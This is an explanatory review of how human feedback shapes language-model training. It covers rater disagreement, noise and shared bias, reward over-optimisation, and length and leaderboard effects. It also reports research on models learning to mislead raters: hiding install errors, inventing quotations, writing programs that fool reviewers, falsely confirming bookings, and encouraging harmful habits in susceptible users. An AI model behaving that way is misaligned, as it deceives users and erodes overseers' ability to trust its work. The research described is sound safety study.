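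One way to tell real disagreement from noise is to ask the same rater again. A rater who changes their answer without learning anything new probably had no firm view. There may be a reason behind an unusual answer if the rater sticks to it, and the psychiatrist who wanted an explicit reminder about AI was an extreme case of such persistence. The developer needs to reword the repeated question, or a careless rater could pass by remembering their last answer. The developer also needs to ask for reasons, because raters can stick to a factual mistake as firmly as to a value.

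### Weighting raters or keeping their differences

If disagreement is noise, a developer can give more weight to the raters who make fewer mistakes. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this without knowing the right answers in advance. The method estimates the true preference in each comparison, uses those estimates to calculate how often each rater is right, and then uses the raters' accuracy to improve the estimated preferences. It repeats these steps until the estimates stabilise.

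Taking raters' accuracy into account can reverse a majority vote. In a simplified case with no ties, suppose three raters who are each right 60% of the time choose A, and two who are each right 90% of the time choose B. A simple vote picks A. But if A and B were equally likely to be better before anyone voted, and the raters err independently, the odds in favour of B are (0.9/0.1)² ÷ (0.6/0.4)³ = 81 ÷ 3.375 = 24 to 1.

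The method also reduces the influence of comparisons on which reliable raters disagree. In the version that Huang and colleagues preferred, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of about 0.88 and an evenly divided one gets 0.5. The method discards comparisons that it classifies as ties, which removed 29% of comparisons in one of their two datasets, compared with 12% under simple averaging.

Models trained this way usually did somewhat better. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate against an older GPT-4 rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. A Qwen model trained with the same basic method fell slightly on that test, from 78.2% to 77.1%, but improved on another. Huang and colleagues tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters, so the gains might not carry over to larger ones. Dropping weak raters may not bring the same gains, since Stiennon and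 colleagues found that leaving out those with poor agreement didn't improve their reward model.

A harsh rater can still be useful if a developer corrects for the harshness. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used a method from educational testing that estimates the quality of each summary, the difficulty of each criterion and the severity of each rater together:

log-odds of a score over the one below = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold

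The threshold corrects for raters who avoid certain parts of the scale. In the raw averages of OpenAI's summary scores, a model trained on news summaries scored higher than the ones trained on human feedback. After the correction, two of the human-feedback models ranked highest, so the choice of statistical method changed the winner. Nobody has independently established which ranking is right. Developers who collect comparisons need this correction less, because a harsh rater is equally harsh on both responses.

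All these methods assess raters mainly by comparing them with other raters. If most people miss an error because the response sounds confident, the one person who looked it up will seem unreliable, and weighting will reduce that person's influence. Huang and colleagues also assume that each comparison has one true preference. Applied to the three psychiatrists, their method would tend to favour whoever agreed most with the other two, but such agreement is a poor reason to choose one approach to treating suicidal patients over another.

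The alternative is to keep the disagreement in the data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe earlier research which found that models trained to predict individual raters instead of the majority can work better on subjective tasks. Jafari and colleagues likewise want training methods that learn from experts' differences. An assistant could then give both dates for Malaysia's independence, or adapt its tone to the user. But Ghafouri and colleagues warn against personalising an assistant to raters who merely read the question differently, in which case the developer should fix the question instead.

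Keeping every view doesn't decide what the assistant should do when it can only do one thing. For example, a reply to someone in distress either includes a reminder that it comes from an AI or doesn't. Raters would probably agree on whether the reminder is there almost as well as Hosking and colleagues' raters agreed about refusals. But the psychiatrists disagreed about whether it should be there, and the answer depends partly on whether the reminder leads people to seek help or drives them away. A developer could learn more about that effect by following up with users than by asking a fourth psychiatrist.

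## Whether rating errors cancel out or grow in training

A rater who is often wrong can still be useful, because developers use many raters. Defenders of human judgement argue that mistakes average out over thousands of comparisons, so the reward signal can be more reliable than any single rater. This works if raters make different mistakes, but if they tend to make the same one, averaging doesn't remove it. Training can then make that mistake far more common in the model's answers than it was in the raters' choices.

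### Averaging independent mistakes

Suppose five raters each pick the better of two responses 65% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.65³ × 0.35² + 5 × 0.65⁴ × 0.35 + 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.76

If each rater is right 65% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority vote of five raters is right about 76% of the time, and that of 25 raters about 94%. But if the same responses fool all of them, the majority is right only 65% of the time, the same as a single rater.

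Real raters are probably somewhere in between. They could average 65% by being right 75% of the time on four-fifths of the comparisons and 25% on the rest, where the worse response sounds more confident. A majority of five would then be right 90% of the time on the ordinary comparisons and 10% on the misleading ones, or 74% overall. Adding raters could never raise the total above 80%, and would make the wrong verdict on the misleading comparisons almost certain.

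In practice, most of the averaging happens in the reward model. If a clear answer beats a muddled one in hundreds of pairs, a few wrong labels make little difference to what the reward model learns. Stiennon and colleagues found that labels were less useful when raters were less sure of them, but still worth including. Doubling the number of comparisons raised their reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points.

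Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested how much random error this process can tolerate. They had a reward model with 70 billion parameters, instead of people, label up to 300,000 pairs of responses. Then they trained much smaller reward models on the labels and used those to pick the best of many new responses. In one version, they drew each label at random using the Bradley-Terry formula, which made errors more likely when two responses were close in quality. This flipped 33.6% of the labels.

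Even so, the quality of the chosen responses kept improving with the number of comparisons M, roughly in line with √(log M), as it had with perfect labels. At 300,000 comparisons, doubling the data again would improve quality only about a tenth as much as going from 600 to 300,000 had. The experiment is good evidence that training can tolerate a lot of random error, but the researchers made the errors independent, so it can't show what happens when raters make the same errors.

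Random error still has a cost. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe a simple case in which a response's score is its true quality plus independent noise. Some of the top-scoring responses are there by luck. If quality and noise both follow a normal distribution, then on average:

true gain = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

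If true quality and rating error vary equally, a response that scores two points above average is typically only one point better than average. Training therefore improves responses by less than their scores rise, but a higher score still indicates a better response. This noise makes training less efficient but doesn't make the answers worse.

### What training does with a shared bias

Shapira and colleagues worked out what happens when raters lean the same way. They start from the exact solution to the RLHF objective described earlier:

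π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x), which does the rescaling, is the average of e^(β × r) over the starting model's responses. Now let g be 1 if a response agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The change in how often the model agrees is:

Cov(g, e^(β × r)) / Z(x)

The covariance is taken over the responses the starting model would give. If the agreeing responses have a higher average e^(β × r) than the others, the covariance is positive and training makes agreement more common. If their average is lower, training makes agreement rarer. The same formula applies to any other behaviour, such as hedging, writing at length or getting the facts right.

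A bias can't do harm if the starting model never agrees with the false belief in question, because g is then always 0, the covariance is zero, and the reward can't amplify agreement. The shift is therefore smallest on questions where the model is already confident of the answer and the user's opinion doesn't change its response.

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correction 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the agreeing answer scores ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 points higher. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β. The table shows the share of answers that agree with the false belief after training, for this case and two others.

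| Optimisation pressure | Raters prefer agreement 60 to 40 | Raters prefer agreement 52 to 48 | Raters prefer correction 60 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| β = 1 | 39% | 32% | 22% |
| β = 5 | 76% | 39% | 5% |
| β = 10 | 96% | 49% | under 1% |

In the last column, the best case for noisy human labels, raters choose the wrong answer 40% of the time, yet strong training on their choices almost eliminates the error. In the second column, raters are wrong 60% of the time and the model ends up wrong 96% of the time. Strong optimisation works much like a vote among a great many raters, so a small majority, right or wrong, determines nearly all of the model's answers. The outcome depends mostly on which answers raters tend to favour on each kind of question, and a developer can't learn that from their average accuracy. Raters who are right 65% of the time overall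 could still be wrong more often than right on medical myths.

The example gives every agreeing answer the same score. In practice scores vary, and a few very high ones can change the outcome. Suppose corrections score 0, while 95% of agreeing answers score −0.5 and the other 5%, which are unusually persuasive, score 2. Agreeing answers score lower on average than corrections, and at β = 1 training reduces agreement slightly, from 30% to 29%. At β = 2 it raises agreement to 57%, because e^(β × r) gives much more weight to the few persuasive answers. A developer who compared only the average scores, or tested only a lightly trained model, would expect the bias to shrink.

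Shapira and colleagues then checked whether real reward models favour responses that agree with the user. They added a user's wrong guess to factual questions. In one example, the user thinks muscle turns into fat without exercise but isn't sure. In other prompts, the user asked whether the model was sure of its first answer. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. They scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

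On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. The share was similar for three reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. The researchers then used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N made the chosen response more likely to agree with the user's mistake on prompts where agreeing responses scored higher on average, and more likely to correct it on the other prompts. A model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

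These results support the predicted direction of change, but they don't show how large the problem is in a commercial assistant. The reward models were small by current standards. The agreeing and correcting responses came from different instructions, so they may also have differed in tone or length, which the researchers didn't control for. A bias in the reward model could also come from its own errors rather than from the raters.

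The theory is also idealised, because it assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any pattern of scores, and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. Real training meets none of these conditions, so the percentages in the table illustrate the mechanism and don't predict what a particular model will do.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the lean towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because that person may hold the mistaken belief. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results only partly fit this. Arena visitors and the crowd workers who played the user both wrote their own prompts, but only the visitors strongly favoured agreement with unsound moral claims.

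### Scores that rise while answers get worse

Training can also go wrong when the raters are right. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarising models against the same reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked raters to judge the summaries. A little training improved the summaries. With more training, the reward model predicted that raters would like them even better, but raters liked them less, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with the raters' judgements.

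Researchers call this over-optimisation. Measuring it precisely would take a huge number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its judgements as correct. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised responses against a small model and scored them with the large one. The small model's score kept climbing, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

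For best-of-N selection, the true gain closely followed a simple formula:

true gain = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constant a sets how quickly quality improves at first, and b sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement as d grows. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2 and returns to zero when d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results well up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

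Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than the researchers had expected. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best true score at almost the same distance.

Simple independent noise only makes the gain smaller than it looks, so it can't explain the downturn. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mostly to the policy moving, during training, towards responses unlike any in the comparisons. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better and keep giving higher scores to answers that have become far too long. More labels for ordinary answers would do little to correct this, however accurate they were.

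Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on raters' choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same pattern appears with these methods and that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits them, with GPT-4 judging the results. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the pattern is consistent across training methods and model sizes.

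Training with a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of short stories, then used these judges to train other models to write. Some judges gave a verdict immediately, and others reasoned first. The judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, the writing model reached a higher peak rating when it trained with a judge that answered immediately. A partly trained judge that was 79.2% accurate also produced a better writing model than a later version of the same judge that was 82.3% accurate.

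The ratings came from a larger model that Raychev and colleagues had trained on Reddit votes. It also answered without reasoning, so it may have shared some preferences with the judges that did best. When they asked a different model to compare a sample of the stories, it preferred those from training with the immediate-answer judges in only 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to be conclusive. The study is therefore weak evidence about which kind of judge is better, but stronger evidence that developers can't use a test on a fixed set of responses to predict how a reward model will behave once a policy is trained against it.

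Developers can detect over-optimisation by asking people to judge the newly trained model, as Stiennon and colleagues did, but this won't reveal a bias those people share with the original raters.

### Length, format and leaderboards

A reasonable preference for summaries that cover more of the post can turn into a bias towards length. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to make small edits that improved summaries, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. It did so 82.8% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred the edits 84.1% of the time. When the edits also made the summary shorter, these figures fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. The reward model's much larger drop shows that it had exaggerated whatever preference for length its raters had.

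Training then exaggerates the preference for length again. Gao and colleagues mention other experiments in which optimised models wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, penalising length didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. A policy that can no longer gain from length may exploit another feature instead. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories from the writing model at its peak began with the same line. The ratings didn't reveal this because each comparison covered only two stories.

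Public leaderboards give developers a similar incentive even when they don't train on the votes, because a high place in rankings such as Arena's is valuable publicity. In April 2025 Meta advertised a second-place rating for its Llama 4 Maverick model. It had entered an experimental version that was tuned for conversation and gave long, chatty answers with plenty of emojis. The version Meta had released for download ranked about 30 places lower when Arena added it. The drop shows how far a developer can move a rating by entering a model suited to the voters, though style may not explain all of it, because the two versions may have differed in other ways.

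Arena also publishes rankings that adjust for style. It adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for answer length and for formatting such as headings, lists and bold text, then estimates how a model would do if the answers matched on these features. This helps with those features, but it can't adjust for flattery or false confidence unless someone measures them too. It may also remove credit for some real quality, since a list is sometimes the clearest way to answer.

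A leaderboard can be misleading even if voters are unbiased. If a developer tests ten equally good versions, and the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, the luckiest version will look about 15 points better than it is. If the developer publishes only that rating, random errors that would otherwise cancel out will look like an improvement.

### Reducing the damage

The most direct remedy is to train less, by keeping β low or stopping early. In the worked example, the model agrees with the false belief 39% of the time at β = 1, compared with 96% at β = 10. But training less also limits the good that training does. When raters lean towards the correction, the model still agrees with the false belief 22% of the time at β = 1, while β = 10 would almost eliminate this. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping early. It limited how far the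 policy moved but didn't improve quality at a given distance, although they warned that this could depend on their settings.

Aouad and colleagues show how the right amount of pressure depends on the data. In their theoretical model, the gain in quality can't exceed:

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons, σ is how much responses vary in quality, and p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise this limit and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising K by only about 2.3.

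This is a guide to how the limit grows, but it doesn't give developers a setting they can copy. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, making the penalty 50 times weaker raised the writing model's peak rating from 357 to 1,122, so their strongest penalty had held back useful training. Developers have to find the turning point by testing, and the accuracy of the judges limits the accuracy of the test.

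Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust scores on which they disagree. If one model gives a strange response a very high score and four others don't, its score is probably a mistake. This has the same weakness as averaging across raters, because reward models trained on the same comparisons will all learn a preference that most of the raters shared. Eisenstein and colleagues (cited by Aouad and colleagues) titled their 2023 paper on the method *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists several related methods, including estimating how uncertain a score is, merging reward models into one, and splitting the reward into parts to isolate what the policy exploits.

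Fresh labels deal more directly with responses that the reward model has never seen. The developer trains the policy for a while, asks people to compare its new answers, updates the reward model and repeats the process. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. Dividing the same total distance d into k rounds should add b × d × ln k to the true gain. Going from one round to four would therefore add as much as going from four to sixteen, with three extra rounds instead of twelve. They hadn't tested this estimate, which assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes later work by Wolf and colleagues, which found that retraining the reward model on new feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

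If new raters share the earlier raters' bias, each round of labelling repeats it. A reward model can learn from fresh labels that raters dislike a 2,000-word reply to a simple question, but it can't learn from them that a pleasant answer is false if the raters believe it.

Shapira and colleagues propose a remedy for sycophancy in particular. When the user's belief is false, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any response that agrees with it. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common:

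λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀))

m₁ is the average of e^(β × r) over the starting model's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over its other responses. In the example where raters favour agreement 60 to 40, λ is ln 1.5, which exactly cancels their preference. The model still agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, however strong the training, because the penalty stops agreement from increasing but doesn't reduce it below its starting level. Of all the policies that avoid an increase, the one trained with this penalty stays closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced.

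Shapira and colleagues haven't tested this minimal penalty in training. They cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. We don't yet know whether the smaller correction preserves more of the other benefits of RLHF.

To apply the penalty, the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement. A model can endorse a belief without saying so, for example by mentioning only the evidence in its favour, and training against the penalty may teach it to endorse beliefs in ways the detector misses. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false, since users are often right and an assistant that avoided agreeing with them would be useless. The developer can check this for trivia questions with an answer key. For a user's account of a quarrel, or a diagnosis that the raters couldn't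 check, the developer would need better information than the raters had, and could also use that information to correct the raters' labels.

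## Whether models learn to mislead the people who rate them

In 2017, the researchers who trained a robot to backflip used the same kind of video comparisons to train a robot hand to grasp objects. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it was grasping the object. OpenAI reported that it solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

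The raters couldn't tell a real grasp from a fake one, so both earned the same reward, and the fake was presumably easier to learn. An assistant's training could go wrong in the same way. If the model can hide an error from the rater, hiding it earns as much reward as fixing it and may be easier. Training makes whatever scored well more likely, so this could happen without any intention to deceive. As training went on, raters would judge the model less accurately, and their rising approval would be mistaken for progress.

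### Raters who see only part of what happened

An assistant that searches the web or runs commands does much of its work out of sight. Someone can give ChatGPT a thumbs-up without having seen the pages its answer came from. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does in such cases. In their model, the rater sees some evidence, forms a belief about what probably happened, and scores the average of the possibilities:

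apparent value = sum of (rater's probability for each possibility × its true value)

Standard RLHF then trains the policy to maximise this apparent value.

Their main example is an assistant installing CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. The rater reads a log of the work. If a normal installation fails, the log shows an error, but the assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages. If the log has no mention of CUDA, the assistant may never have tried to install it, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the failure.

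Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 points, not trying is worth 0, and a failure with an error message is worth −2. A hidden failure is worth −4, because the user doesn't know that anything needs repairing. If installation works half the time, running it openly is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2 on average, and hiding errors is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1. But a rater who sees a log with neither a success nor an error message may think the assistant didn't try. If the rater gives probability p to a hidden failure, they will score the log −4p, so hiding errors will appear to be worth 3 − 2p on average. This is more than the 2 points for running it openly whenever p is below one half. If p is 0.2, for example, hiding errors appears to be worth 2.6, and training would teach the assistant to hide errors.

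Lang and colleagues say a policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the best policy, raters overestimate its value by more and its apparent value is higher.

More suspicious raters would stop this, but they can cause the opposite problem. In a second example, the assistant installs NumPy, a package for numerical computing, and the log shows nothing if the installation works. A rater who assumes that an empty log means nothing was done will push the assistant to print a detailed log that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a PhD student who spends a weekly meeting proving that they worked hard, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

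They proved that if the same events always produce the same evidence, and RLHF prefers a worse policy to the truly best one, then the worse policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and raters who choose sensibly given what they believe, so real raters could do worse. In small simulations, the assistant switched to hiding errors exactly where the theory predicted.

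A developer who knows what raters could see, and what they would infer from it, can correct for both when fitting the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where standard RLHF had failed, and it produced the best policy in three, though they attributed one success to luck. The correction can't work when the raters' choices don't contain the necessary information. For example, a successful software installation looks the same to a rater whether or not the assistant had arranged to hide errors, so more comparisons can't show how much the rater would mind the hiding. The developer would also have to know each rater's beliefs, which is difficult.

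### A test with real judges

We can't determine from theory whether ordinary training produces this behaviour in language models. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for it on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult coding problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

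For the passage questions, the researchers trained models against two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena. They didn't have enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the coding task, so they gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests. They meant this to imitate human reviewers, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

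The researchers then hired people to judge answers the models gave before and after training, without telling them which were which. The 35 judges for the passage questions, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

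| | Passage questions, reward from verdicts on arguments | Passage questions, reward from Arena votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often judges approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that judges accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. The false-positive rate, in the last row, rose by 24.1 percentage points with the first reward and 18.3 points for programs. In the first column, the judges did worse than chance after training. They were still making an effort, since they used their full three minutes on the passage questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

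The models had become better at defending wrong answers. Before training, a model might argue for one answer and then switch to the other, which revealed the error. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. On a question about funding for open-access journals, the trained model made up quotations with precise economic figures, and a judge cited those figures as a reason to agree.

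Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of the three to five tests a reviewer wrote, while those from the original model typically failed the first. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers had to rely more on their tests. One passed only 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the original model's program, but the reviewer's tests didn't reveal its errors.

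Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on whether their answers were correct. These models became more accurate and misled people much less. This suggests that the misleading behaviour came from a reward that didn't always match the truth, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

Wen and colleagues had less success in detecting the problem. They tried an earlier method that uses a model's internal activity to detect flawed programs. It had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write bad code when its prompt contained a trigger, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' models.

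### The story that the reward model never saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these results and found that much of the passage experiment may have been measuring something else. While reproducing the study in order to build on it, they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

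The reward model was given the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the passage. It couldn't check whether an answer was right, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right. The policy wasn't given much of the passage either, because the code cut each one from an average of about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, to 482. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set no longer contained enough to settle the question. Training on such passages can teach a policy to write arguments that sound right, but can't teach it to be right more often.

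Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the reward based on Arena votes, and gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. They used Llama 3.1 as the policy because Llama 2 couldn't take in such long texts. They also had the policy reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions so that it could tell real quotations from invented ones. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed at around 50%.

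They made several changes at once, so they also ran a version that kept the new model and prompts but removed the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows that access to the passage accounted for most of the improvement. When they reproduced the original experiment, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. It did not fall in this version, so that part of the original result must have depended on the older model or its prompts.

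Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three setups and hired no human judges, so we don't know how convincing their improved model's remaining wrong answers were. A model can become both more accurate and better at defending its mistakes, and the false-positive rate measures only how well it defends them.

They didn't rerun the programming experiment, though they found problems there too. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But they said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs.

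Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model, because real raters don't have time to check a long article for every answer. They said that earlier research had also used judges who couldn't see the text, and that they had never told a model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so. They added that popular training software often shortens texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones.

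Chandna and colleagues objected that judges in the earlier research had other help, such as a tool that checked quotations, and that the paper didn't mention these design choices. The second criticism is a little too strong, because an appendix table lists what the reward model received and omits the passage, though a reader could easily miss what that implies.

The reply is a reasonable defence of studying weak supervision, but it doesn't make the passage experiment a good guide to ordinary RLHF. At a normal reading speed, someone with three minutes could read about a fifth of a typical passage, or look for a quotation that the argument relies on. That is poor supervision, but it would still catch some of the invented evidence that the reward model could not. And no developer who wanted correct answers would hide most of the passage from the policy. The 24-point rise is best read as showing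 what can happen near the extreme, when neither the policy nor its judge has the facts.

The programming result is more convincing. The policy was given most of the problems in full, and the reward resembled what reviewers do. But the reward came from running tests, not human opinion, so the result is also a warning for people who prefer automatic checks. An incomplete check can train a model to write programs that fool human reviewers too.

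The criticism does not invalidate the human data either. Raters who could read the passage and were paid to judge correctly accepted more wrong answers from the models after training than before. A developer who tracked only the raters' approval would have concluded that all three models had improved.

### Training on thumbs-ups

Chandna and colleagues accepted that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Carroll had already co-written a study of that incentive, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The study trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from users played by language models.

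They built four settings. In the first, a user tells a therapy-style chatbot that they are tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing. In the second, an assistant tries to make a booking and gets an error that the user can't see. In the third, a user asks whether to try something harmful for the first time. In the fourth, a user asks about politics. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training and mostly behaved well.

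Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The chatbot encouraged people's addictions, the adviser left out the risks, and the political assistant agreed with extreme views more strongly than before. The booking assistant told users their bookings had gone through when they hadn't. The booking case closely matches Lang and colleagues' analysis, because the simulated user couldn't see the error and tended to rate the assistant lower for admitting it.

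Probably not every user of a therapy chatbot would reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues had only 2% of the simulated users in that setting give a thumbs-up when the chatbot endorsed their harmful plans. The model learned to treat those users badly and everyone else well. It told them apart by details in their background information, such as a tendency to depend on the therapist.

This follows from how the reward adds up. Suppose one user in fifty is susceptible, and these users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of cautious advice 20% of the time, while the rates are reversed for everyone else. A model that encourages everybody would earn approval only 21.4% of the time. Cautious advice for everybody would earn 88.6%, and giving each group what it likes would earn 90%. Training can raise approval by that last 1.4 points, but a developer who looks at average approval would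 hardly notice the difference between a safe model and one that harms the susceptible users.

Standard public tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal it either. The models' scores often barely changed, and they didn't change at all when 2% of users were susceptible.

Williams and colleagues then tried two kinds of safeguard. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into the training, up to three-quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on the safety tests, which could make a developer more confident in a model that was still harmful.

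Before training, they also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the assistant had behaved badly. This often helped, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter missed. The booking assistant stopped lying about bookings and began talking people out of making them. It suggested to one simulated user, who wanted tickets for an international film festival, that reading subtitles for several films might be tiring. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll compared this to whack-a-mole, in which each fix leaves the incentive in place and the next version of the behaviour is harder to spot.

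The researchers decided which simulated users would reward harmful answers, so their results can't show how many real people would do so. The results are still strong evidence about how training on such feedback affects a model. The researchers also acknowledge that the setting about trying something harmful was unrealistic, because the simulated users who went ahead had a good experience. Testing this on real users would be expensive, and hard to justify ethically in a therapy setting. Williams and colleagues cited Wen and colleagues' study as evidence that real people can be misled, but that evidence has since weakened.

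### Why users are easier targets than raters

Williams et al. and Chandna et al. both distinguish user feedback from paid raters' feedback. An assistant usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn tricks that work on raters in general, such as a confident tone, but can't adapt them to one person. Users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, and an assistant with a memory may know about a user's habits, beliefs and troubles before the conversation starts. It can use this information to personalise its help, but also to learn which users will rate bad advice highly.

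The distinction isn't always clear. Raters who hold their own conversations with a model, as Anthropic's early crowd workers did, also give it information about themselves. Anything that all raters miss, such as a hidden booking error, misleads both groups equally.

Developers can also give trained raters more help than they can give users. They can show a rater the error message, supply the source document, allow more time, and review some of the rater's verdicts. They could show users more of the assistant's work too, but most people won't check a restaurant booking before pressing thumbs-up. This is a substantial reason to prefer trained raters on questions of fact, even though users know best what they wanted.

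### What happens with real users

Meta has published two accounts of training on feedback from real users, and both efforts ran into problems. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a user would react to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot with a heart. They combined its prediction with rewards for helpfulness and safety, then tested the resulting versions of the chatbot on the public. The version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, or roughly 28 more per 100,000 messages, since only about one message in a thousand had received a heart before. That version's score from the helpfulness reward model, which was trained on raters' judgements, fell by 16%.

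People often give a heart as a conversation ends, so the model learned to end conversations. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, when a user greeted the model, it said it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day.

This is reward hacking, but it doesn't deceive anyone, because users can see that the chatbot is saying goodbye. Han and colleagues also found that the model that predicted hearts was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, which is more relevant to deception. Training on that model alone would have done little to favour a true answer over a false but cheerful one.

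*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a later report from Meta, describes 15 versions of a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team tried predicting several user signals, including thumbs-ups and whether people kept talking, but decided that the predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward. Users tended to skip the thumbs-up when the model asked a useful clarifying question, and give it later for the final answer. They also gave it during friendly goodbyes, so the predictor gave flattery higher scores. OpenAI had been forced to withdraw its GPT-4o update because of flattery. The team kept trained raters' preferences as the main reward, and used the user signals only to help choose examples for the model to imitate.

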